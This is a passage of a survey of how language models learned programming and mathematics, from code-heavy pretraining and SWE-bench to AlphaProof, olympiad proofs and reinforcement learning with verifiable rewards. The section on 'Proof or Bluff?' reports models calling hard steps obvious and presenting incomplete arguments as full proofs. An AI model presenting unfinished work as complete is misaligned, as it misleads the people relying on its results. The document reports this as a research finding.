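One possible explanation is familiarity with the format. When a language model uses a tool, such as a search engine, it has to write a command full of braces, colons and quotation marks. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) argues that a model whose training data is 65 per cent code assigns these sequences a high probability from the start, because they are common in source code and rare in ordinary prose. That may well explain gains in tool use, but it explains less about the hedgehog formulas. Petty and colleagues found that code made almost no difference to how many of their models' formulas had balanced brackets, but that the models trained on more code were better at working out who ate what.

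Kim and colleagues instead favour the explanation that code gives models practice in keeping track of changes. Variables hold values much as boxes hold objects, and knowing the current values helps a model predict the next line of a program. Ordinary source code rarely shows those values, so the model has to infer them.

*CWM* (2025) describes Meta's Code World Model, a model with 32 billion parameters trained partly on execution traces, which record the values of a program's variables as it runs. If a program sets x to 3 and then doubles it, the trace shows 3 after the first line and 6 after the second. Meta's researchers recorded traces of more than 120 million Python functions. They also recorded 3 million attempts by AI agents to repair faults in software projects, including unsuccessful ones, because a failed command also shows how a computer responds. These records contain much more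 than the inputs and outputs that Bender and Koller had withheld from the learner in their Java thought experiment.

The researchers measured the effect by training four smaller models that differed only in the last trillion of their 7 trillion tokens. Adding traces to a mixture that already included records of proposed code changes raised the share of programs whose output the model could predict from 44.6 to 73.9 per cent. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, barely changed, going from 18.6 to 18.4 per cent. Adding the agents' repair attempts brought it to 22.1 per cent, a suggestive but not large gain of about 18 problems out of 500.

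So practice in following variables makes a model much better at that task, but the improvement did not carry over to repairing software. A repair also requires finding the right file among hundreds, reproducing the fault and checking that the change has broken nothing else. The agents' records contain a great deal of this work, while the traces contain little. Even for predicting outputs, the finished Code World Model was more accurate when it reasoned in ordinary language (94.3 per cent) than when it wrote out every variable in a trace (87.7 per cent), though the reasoning took more than twice as many tokens.

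A third idea is that code helps because of its strict structure, regardless of its meaning. If so, meaningless sequences with the same kind of structure should help too. Researchers have tested this by training models on such sequences in a short phase before pretraining, called pre-pretraining. The simplest sequences are strings of brackets such as ( [ ( ] ) ), in which every bracket that opens must eventually close. Others come from cellular automata, grids of cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from the states of its neighbours. To predict the next state of the grid, a model has to work out the rule from examples.

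*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that a first phase of training on cellular automata lowered the perplexity of models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters by up to 6 per cent on web text, mathematics and code. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss in nats, so a 6 per cent reduction means that the loss fell by about 0.06. By the Chinchilla formula, that is roughly the difference in loss between GPT-3 and Chinchilla, although small models have much more room for improvement. Cellular automata also worked better than ordinary web text in the first phase. The researchers hope eventually to do nearly all pretraining on artificial data and use a small, carefully chosen corpus to teach the meanings of words, which would largely remove the limit imposed by the supply of human text.

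Other results from 2026 make that seem far off. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) is encouraging because it finds benefits for code and informal mathematics that persist after fine-tuning. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) extends the search to music and protein sequences. But *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) finds that models progressively lose what they learned from the artificial data once training on natural language begins, and concludes that the start of training is a poor time to use such data. It also notes that the original effect was small. In the largest early experiment with brackets, the loss of a billion-parameter model fell by only about 0.6 per cent.

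It is also uncertain what models learn from the brackets. If the benefit comes from learning grammar, sequences without a grammar should help less. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares two bracket languages with two structured tasks that have no formal grammar, and with a control that gives the model more ordinary text. As the title indicates, the benefit persists in larger models, but the grammatical explanation does not hold up.

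The quality of the code may matter as much as its structure. Web code varies in quality, and a model may learn more from one clean, correct example than from many careless ones. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the web code in a code-only corpus with formally verified synthetic Python problems, natural-language reasoning improved by 9 per cent and programming by 45 per cent.

These explanations are compatible, and no experiment has separated them. All the carefully controlled experiments on mixtures used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, so the best share of code could be different for a much larger model. The experiments do rule out the strong claim that training on code makes a model a better reasoner in general, because the gains are mostly a few per cent and come with losses elsewhere.

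### Programming ability in late 2026

HumanEval's problems are a few lines long, and the best models soon solved nearly all of them. In 2023 Carlos Jimenez and colleagues introduced SWE-bench, which uses real problem reports from Python projects on GitHub. The model receives a report and the project's files, and must change the code so that it passes the tests that came with the original fix. The best model in their study solved about 2 per cent of the problems. In 2024 OpenAI had programmers screen the problems for fairness and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

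Meta's Code World Model solved 53.9 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified in September 2025. It solved 65.8 per cent when it made 16 attempts at each problem and chose among them using tests it had written itself. *CWM* also shows that the score depends heavily on the harness. In two harnesses built by other developers, the same model solved between 36 and 43 per cent with one attempt. Two months later, Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

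By then the remaining failures were due more to flaws in the test than to the models' limitations. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, so an excellent programmer might have scored only about 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise their scores. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

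METR tests models on tasks of very different lengths rather than on a single set of similar problems. It times skilled people on the tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not the model's speed, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

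In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Since 2024 it had doubled about every 89 days. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, or about a month of progress at that rate.

A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to half. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and in May METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because the strongest models fail too few of its current tasks to locate that point. Longer tasks would solve this, but they are expensive because someone has to pay skilled people for days or weeks of work on each one. A horizon is also a poor guide to reliability, since by definition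 the model fails half of the tasks of that length.

As fewer benchmarks remain useful, large single projects have become more important as evidence. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, reported that AI had ported it in 11 days, a job of 535,496 lines of code. Porting a program means rewriting it in another language, or for another system, while keeping its behaviour the same. A person who ported 500 lines a day would need almost three years. However, the task was unusually favourable, because the old program already defines everything the new one should do, and anyone can run the two side by side to find mistakes. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, so the report also comes from a company that sells AI for programming.

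Most software has no older version to copy, and someone has to decide what is worth building. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of programmers using AI. Coding activity rose by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

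Amdahl's law offers one explanation. Suppose that writing code used to take a fraction f of the work on a release, that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. Releases become 1.3 times as frequent if:

1 / (1 − f + f/2.8) = 1.3

The solution is f ≈ 0.36, so the figures would make sense if programmers had spent about a third of their effort writing code and the rest planning, reviewing, testing and agreeing on what to do. If so, the benefit will grow as AI takes over more of those other tasks.

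Less hopefully, programmers may be starting more projects that they never finish, or AI may write three lines where a person would write one, so that activity rises without more work getting done. The downloads suggest that demand is also a limit, because more releases do not create more people who need them. Whichever explanation is right, the amount of code that AI writes is a poor measure of what the code achieves, including when AI companies report how much of their own code their models now write.

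## Mathematics learned from papers and proof checkers, 2020 to 2025

In 2021 language models could already write short programs, but they could hardly do mathematics. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions in the United States. Every problem has a single final answer, such as 2/3, which a program can compare with the key. GPT-3 got about 5 per cent right. The best model, a GPT-2 with extra training on mathematical exercises, got 6.9 per cent. Six university students tried 20 of the problems in an hour. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

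Larger models did only slightly better. Making GPT-2 fifteen times larger raised its score from 5.4 to 6.9 per cent, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the same figure and called it impractical, since GPT-3 had fewer than 10^12. They concluded that the field would probably need new algorithms.

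### Minerva

Google's Minerva scored 50.3 per cent a year later. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, started from PaLM, a general language model, and continued training it on mathematical text, still using next-token prediction. The text included 21 billion tokens from arXiv, where researchers post papers, and 17.5 billion from web pages with formulas. They took care to keep the formulas intact when they converted the pages to text.

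| Model | Parameters | One attempt per problem | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | 8.8% | not reported |
| Minerva | 8 billion | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| Minerva | 62 billion | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| Minerva | 540 billion | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The forecast was right about the effect of scaling alone. Extending the GPT-2 trend to PaLM's size gives about 10 per cent, and PaLM scored 8.8 per cent. But the smallest Minerva outscored a PaLM more than 60 times its size because it was trained on more mathematics. Most of the improvement therefore came from better training text, which the forecast had held fixed, and the rest came from voting.

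Minerva votes by writing up to 256 solutions to the same problem, and a program submits the most common final answer. This works because a problem can have many wrong answers but usually has only one right answer. If a model is right 30 per cent of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10 per cent of the time, the right answer will almost always win a vote among 64 solutions. If the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, voting makes it less likely to submit the right answer.

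The 62-billion-parameter Minerva reached the right final answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5 per cent of the problems, nearly twice its score with voting. Some of these answers were right by luck. The researchers examined cases where only one of the 256 attempts was correct, and estimated that about 30 per cent of those solutions used faulty reasoning. In single attempts, faulty reasoning produced about 8 per cent of correct answers overall and 30 per cent at the hardest level.

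One problem is to count the whole numbers from 25 to 250 that are not perfect cubes. The range contains 226 numbers, including four cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222. Minerva instead cubed 25 and 250, took logarithms of the results, calculated 7 − 4 + 1 = 4, and also arrived at 222.

People can miss such errors too. Another problem asks for the value of:

sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) × sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4)

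Minerva ignored the sines, added and subtracted the numbers, and multiplied 0.9 by 0.1. The answer, 0.09, is right, but the correct factors are about 0.80 and 0.11. The researchers classified this solution as correct reasoning with some steps unexplained.

"Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models" found little sign that Minerva had memorised the test problems. None of the 100 problems on which its solutions agreed most strongly appeared in the closest matches from the web pages it was trained on. Changing the wording or the numbers in twenty problems it had solved did not systematically lower its accuracy.

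### Szegedy's argument

Many mathematical problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to compare with a key. A proof checker can handle them, and would also catch Minerva's faulty steps, but people have written very little of known mathematics in a formal language. Christian Szegedy, then at Google, thought that a machine could do the translation itself and learn to reason along the way. Szegedy (2019), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, a draft of a paper he published in 2020, argues as follows:

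1. Anything that people can specify exactly, such as a program, a chip or a physical model, is open to mathematical reasoning. A machine that could learn any branch of mathematics would therefore be able to reason in general.
2. Existing formal mathematics is too small to learn this from. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took over 20 person-years.
3. The machine cannot just explore on its own, because nobody knows how to define an interesting theorem. It would produce an alien mathematics that people could neither follow nor use.
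4. It should therefore read human papers and textbooks, translate their statements into a formal language and try to prove them.
5. Translations that turn out to be true, but not trivially true, are probably faithful. Training on them improves the translator, which gives the prover more to practise on. A better prover can also fill larger gaps in human writing, which helps the translator.
6. The result would be a superhuman mathematician, and later a programmer that delivers each program with a proof that it meets its specification.

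Lenat's AM had relied on hand-written rules to decide what was interesting, and it soon stopped finding interesting results. Szegedy's machine would instead learn what matters from mathematicians' writing.

The plan depends on the prover catching bad translations. Here is a statement in English, adapted from a school problem: "When the girls at a school line up in rows of eight, seven are left over. If they line up in rows of four, three are left over." In Lean, it becomes:

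```
theorem girls (n : ℕ) (h : n % 8 = 7) : n % 4 = 3 := by
  omega
```

The first line introduces a whole number n, which is the number of girls, and the assumption h that dividing n by 8 leaves a remainder of 7. The claim, after the next colon, is that dividing n by 4 leaves a remainder of 3. The word "omega" calls a Lean procedure that proves simple facts about whole numbers. If the translator writes n % 4 = 2 instead, the claim is false and no proof exists, so the learner finds out something is wrong. But if it writes n % 8 = 9, no number satisfies the assumption, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. This is why Szegedy required translations to be true in a nontrivial way, although he admitted that this idea was "a bit fuzzy".

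He described four ways the process could fail. The first translator might be too weak to get it started. Bad translations might go undetected and train the translator to make more of them. The system might get stuck on statements it could never prove. Or it might formalise one branch of mathematics and never manage the next. To make these failures less likely, he proposed that the system read pages as images, predict roughly where each statement belongs in a numerical map of formal mathematics, and search for true theorems nearby, rather than translate directly. Language models were later able to translate directly from text.

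The weakest part of Szegedy's argument is the move from mathematics to reasoning in general. His forecast that machines would surpass people in general reasoning within a decade depends heavily on it. Yet he claims only that the machine could cope with other sciences once somebody had formalised them precisely. In medicine or economics, deciding what to measure and what to ignore is often the hardest part, and a proof checker cannot help with that. The published paper's forecast of a "human level mathematical reasoning engine" is more modest but also vague. *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, from the mathematician Michael Harris's newsletter Silicon Reckoner, questions whether there is exactly one human level.

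### Translating contest problems

Two years later, Szegedy and several colleagues tried a small version of the plan in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). They gave Codex a few example translations and asked it to turn problems from the MATH benchmark into Isabelle, another formal language. They checked 150 translations by hand and found 38 (25.3 per cent) to be perfect. This was more than they had expected, because Isabelle code could have made up at most about 0.18 per cent of Codex's training data and the web had hardly any examples of the same statement in both English and Isabelle.

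Many of the mistakes came from definitions. In one problem, Codex assumed that Isabelle already had a property called "linear" for straight-line functions. After the researchers added an example about a line to the prompt, Codex translated the problem correctly.

The researchers then had Codex translate 3,908 problems, and 3,363 of the translations were valid Isabelle. A separate model with 700 million parameters proved 782 of these. After the researchers trained it on those proofs, it proved 1,011 on its second attempt. Its success rate on a standard test of formal contest problems rose from 29.9 to 34.0 per cent after the first round of training and to 35.2 per cent after the second.

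Judging by the sample of 150, many of the translated theorems probably differed in meaning from the original problems. This is less of a problem for training a prover, because Isabelle had checked every proof, and a valid proof of the wrong theorem is still useful training data. Since the prover could learn from mistranslated theorems, its gains did not show that the translator could improve. Codex, the translator, stayed the same throughout, so Wu and colleagues tested only whether feedback improved the prover. The second round helped much less than the first, though two rounds are too few to tell where the gains would stop.

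### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind ran the largest test of the idea. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean. They modelled it on AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Proving theorems doesn't involve an opponent, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems instead. A translator based on Google's Gemini model turned about a million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements.

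A Lean proof is usually a series of commands called tactics. Lean displays what remains to be proved, and AlphaProof's neural network suggests several tactics. Lean tries each one and returns either an error or a new list of things to prove. Because the possibilities multiply at every step, the network also estimates how far each partial proof is from completion, and the search concentrates on the most promising ones. Some tactics split the task into parts that must all be proved. A proof by induction, for instance, needs a proof of the first case and a proof that each case leads to the next.

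The network learned first from code, mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs, and then through reinforcement learning. When the search found a proof, training made the successful tactics more likely and improved the network's estimates of how much work remained. The improved network could prove harder statements, and those proofs became training material. AlphaProof also tried to disprove statements, so it could learn even from false translations.

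For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continued to learn during the test. It generated many variants of each problem, such as special cases or weaker versions of the claim, and trained on them with the same kind of reinforcement learning. Training on the easier variants could then help it solve the original. Lean checked every attempt, so nobody had to supply a solution.

Google DeepMind (2024) tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school students with six problems worth 7 points each. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of about 600 students had solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points, equivalent to a silver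 medal and one point short of gold.

The problems were new, so AlphaProof could not have remembered the solutions. But people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while the students had nine hours for all six. The result supports Szegedy's idea that a machine can learn a great deal by proving automatically translated statements. It is less informative about automatic translation, because DeepMind did not use it for the test problems, where a single error would have spoiled the test.

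### Altered word problems

Three months after the olympiad, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that language models did not really reason about mathematics. They built their test, GSM-Symbolic, from 100 problems in GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems. They turned each problem into a template with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of it. A model that understands a problem should do equally well if Sophie is changed to Liam and 31 blocks to 46.

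Most models' scores varied from one set of 100 problems to the next, and were usually lower than on the original set. The variation alone is weak evidence, because a model with a 95 per cent chance of solving each problem would typically score about 2 points above or below 95 on a set of 100 by chance. The lower averages are more worrying because they suggest that some original problems had leaked into the training text, though less convenient numbers could also have made the arithmetic harder. The strongest models' scores barely fell. GPT-4o, released by OpenAI earlier that year, scored about 95 per cent on both versions.

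Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis. Such remarks lowered GPT-4o's score from about 95 to 63 per cent, and the scores of some small models fell far more. The score of OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, fell to 77 per cent.

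Sensitivity to irrelevant details is a real weakness, but it may have more to do with what models expect from a school problem than with an inability to reason. Nearly every number in a textbook problem is there for a reason, and a pupil could also wonder whether the small kiwis were supposed to count. The broader conclusion, that models merely match patterns from their training text, did not hold up well. By the following summer, later models were solving new olympiad problems, which can't be solved by changing a few names and numbers in a remembered solution. However, olympiad problems rarely contain irrelevant remarks, so they don't test whether models are still distracted by them.

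### Proofs in ordinary language

A few months earlier, the models had seemed very weak at proofs. In March 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues gave several leading models the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the contest. Experienced judges marked the full solutions as they would a student's. Every model in the first round earned less than 5 per cent of the points. OpenAI's o3-mini got about 2 per cent, although it could find the final answers to most problems in an easier contest from the same year.

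*Proof or Bluff?* describes models that skipped difficult steps by calling them obvious, generalised from a few small cases and presented the result as a complete proof. The same problem had appeared with Minerva's cubes, but here a correct answer reached by luck earned no points. By then, developers had trained many models by rewarding correct final answers, which does not discourage false steps that lead to the right number.

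The scores then rose quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released within days of the contest, earned about 24 per cent on the same problems. In July it earned 13 of 42 points, or 31 per cent, on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where a bronze medal required 19 points. Later that week, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold. The models read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limits. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own.

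Some of the ability was already present in the public model. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly criticise and rewrite its solutions, and reported that it could then solve the same five problems. In their first version, they gave it a hint about the method for two of the problems. The harness evidently made a large difference, as the model had scored 31 per cent without much help.

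Even models that perform at gold-medal level still fail to solve many contest problems. *MathNet* (2026) collects 30,676 olympiad-level problems from 47 countries and two decades of competitions. On its problem-solving benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4 per cent and GPT-5 scored 69.3 per cent. Many of the problems and their solutions have been public for years, so these scores may somewhat overstate the models' ability.

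The gold medals nevertheless weaken the case that machines need a proof checker to become good mathematicians. In one year, Google DeepMind went from a system that worked in Lean for days to one that wrote prose in hours and scored higher. Formal proofs may have helped in training, since Google mentioned using theorem-proving data but didn't explain how much of it, if any, was formal. Aristotle, a formal system from the company Harmonic, solved the same five problems in Lean that month. But the two prose-writing models took the exam without the translation or checking that were central to Szegedy's plan.

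The olympiad solutions were easy to grade without a proof checker because there were only six problems, the graders knew how to solve them, and each solution was a few pages long. Checking hundreds of long, model-written proofs of new theorems would take far more expert readers, and readers miss errors, as the researchers did with Minerva's sines. Szegedy still regards formal mathematics as the way past this limit. In TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, he presents it as a source of checked training data for models that surpass human scientists in specialised fields.

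This depends on accurate translation. In October 2024, *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* reported that GPT-4 still had trouble translating statements. Progress was much faster in 2025. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026) describe how autoformalization helped complete an existing project to formalize the prime number theorem and related results. They also note that people had checked and corrected translations and spelled out the proofs in more detail for the machine.

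The first challenge on the slides is to establish that the formal statement matches the original. Lean cannot check this, because the original is not part of its input. A mathematician who trusts Lean can skip a thousand-line proof, but still has to read the statement and every definition it uses. For the problem of the girls in their rows, this takes a few seconds. In a new area of mathematics, where the definitions may fill many pages, it can take an expert much longer, and a mistake is as easy to miss as a 9 in place of a 7.

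## Learning from the model's own checked attempts, 2024 to 2026

AlphaProof learned from proofs that Lean had checked, but reinforcement learning also works with simpler verifiers, such as answer keys and test suites. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the systems in which this kind of training became central. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and much of the later research uses the same algorithm.

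### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek built R1-Zero from a base model with 671 billion parameters, which had only been pretrained. DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions because it suspected that human solutions would limit the methods the model tried.

Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 problems.
2. A program gives every answer a reward. It compares the result of a mathematics problem with a key and runs code on tests. The model also earns a reward for keeping its reasoning separate from its final answer.
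3. The program compares each reward with the average for the same problem.
4. Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and the tokens of below-average answers less probable.

The strength of the adjustment depends on a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If three answers were right and one wrong, each right answer would get 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so the answer with the rarer result has the larger effect in both cases.

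If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from such a group, and *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes that training stagnates when the model never finds a correct solution. With groups of 16, a problem that the model solves half of the time almost always gives a mix of right and wrong answers, but one that it solves once in a thousand attempts does so only 1.6 per cent of the time.

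All tokens in an answer share the same advantage, so a mistake in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. These errors in credit average out only over many attempts, and R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in 10,400 training steps.

The model's average score on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American high-school contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent with one attempt per problem. The first version of the paper gave a final score of about 71 per cent. A majority vote among 16 attempts reached 86.7 per cent. The model also began to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Both the score and the length of answers jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length at step 8,200, so some of the improvement came from the model being able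 to finish more of its answers.

DeepSeek did not include examples of people checking their work in R1-Zero's training program, but the base model's pretraining data probably contained many. DeepSeek acknowledges that this data included a lot of mathematical reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. It says the data enabled the base model to generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

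### Yue's objection

Reinforcement learning might never add anything new if it selects from what the base model can already write. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models and their reinforcement-trained versions hundreds of attempts at the same problems. They mostly used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

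The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. On one benchmark, a base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell.

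An invented example shows how training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve over many attempts. A base model solves problem A in 30 per cent of its attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, it solves A 95 per cent of the time and B never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 16 to 47.5 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems like B, which the base model rarely solves. Training commits the model to one approach to such problems, and if that approach is wrong, the model stops producing the occasional correct solution.

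Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, similar to those of its own most typical answers, though they tested this on only two problems. Distillation, or fine-tuning a model on solutions written by a stronger one, by contrast raised scores at every number of attempts.

Guessing alone does not seem to explain the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems (they set aside an ambiguous seventh), and the trained model for four of six. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because a guessed program rarely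 passes a whole set of tests.

### Longer training and combined skills

One reply is that Yue and colleagues stopped training too early. Mingjie Liu and colleagues developed a method called ProRL, in which they trained for many more steps on a wider variety of tasks. Reinforcement learning usually penalises a model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, so they periodically reset this copy to let the model keep changing. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL expanded what the model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar kinds of problem, but the model stopped improving on others.

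*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation for this pattern. Models often change so little during reinforcement learning that a simple linear approximation around the base model describes them well. Hard problems add little to the average score, but they do the most to expand what the model can solve. Long training on unfamiliar tasks gives the model time to move further from its starting point. The model still needs some successes to learn from, so *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it needs outside help, such as a planned sequence of problems, to get past its original limits.

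Another reply is that a model can build new abilities by combining old ones. Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model that can apply two functions separately can learn through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of the other. *Composition-RL* (2026) does something similar with ordinary mathematics problems, using the answer to one as a number in the next. For example, the model might have to find the remainder when 100 is divided by 7, multiply it by 10, and count the primes below the result. The remainder is 2, and there are eight primes below 20. After training on such pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69 per cent of chains of three problems, compared with 40 per cent after training on single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent.

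Practice on separate skills seems much less useful. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned pairs of mathematical skills separately, often with more than 69 per cent accuracy on each, but usually failed at problems that needed both. They scored close to zero on problems that called for a new strategy. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks.

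Results conflict on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills without first seeing examples of them combined. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from chains of two problems to chains of three to five, but only if the model had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples it did not improve at all, even though it had the separate skills. *Select and Improve* describes this as in tension with Yuan's result. A plausible reason is that the model almost never completed a chain by chance, so the attempts in each group were all wrong and gave it nothing to learn from.

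Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of solutions in the number game Countdown. The player combines a few given numbers to reach a target, for instance 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 (7 × 3 + 5 − 2). Models trained on small games could play larger ones and wrote expressions with shapes that had not appeared in training. They first learned expressions that divide into equal halves, and continued to have trouble with some deeply nested ones.

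Combined skills also make it harder to say what counts as new. If a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half of the time, it will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 99 per cent, it will succeed 82 per cent of the time. One could call this sharpening, because each step was within the base model's reach, but no practical number of attempts would have produced the solution before. Yue and colleagues concede that even sampling tokens at random would solve any problem after an astronomical number of tries.

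### Random rewards

Training can sometimes improve a model even when the rewards don't depend on its answers being correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was rewarded at random. Its score on MATH-500, a selection from the MATH benchmark, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that rewards for the right format, and even for wrong answers, also helped.

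Memorisation probably explains part of this. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model of similar size. Its pretraining data must have included much of the benchmark, and almost any further training might have helped it recall the answers. Most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

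Another explanation is clipping, a part of the algorithm that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent, while a token at 90 per cent can never reach its limit of 108 per cent. Random updates might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which would help Qwen2.5-Math because it tends to reason by writing code and does well that way. Later researchers calculated that this bias is too small to matter, and saw gains in other models too. Qwen2.5-Math's starting score is also uncertain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the model is very sensitive to details of the prompt, such as an instruction to put the answer in a box.

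*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) went further and replaced the questions with random tokens as well. The effects of training differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction alone seems to bring out useful habits, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

These results make it risky to infer from a higher score that a model learned from its reward, especially if the benchmark is older than the model. AIME 2024 took place before DeepSeek finished its base model, so R1-Zero's result is open to some doubt. However, DeepSeek tried to keep test problems out of its training data and tested its models on newer problems. R1-Zero's 62-point rise is also far larger than the gains from random rewards.

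### The dispute in late 2026

By late 2026, researchers were looking more closely at how reinforcement learning changes an answer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a base model and its reinforcement-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the answer, but the trained model supplied the next token wherever their most likely next tokens differed. The trained model supplied about 4 per cent of the tokens, and this recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement from training.

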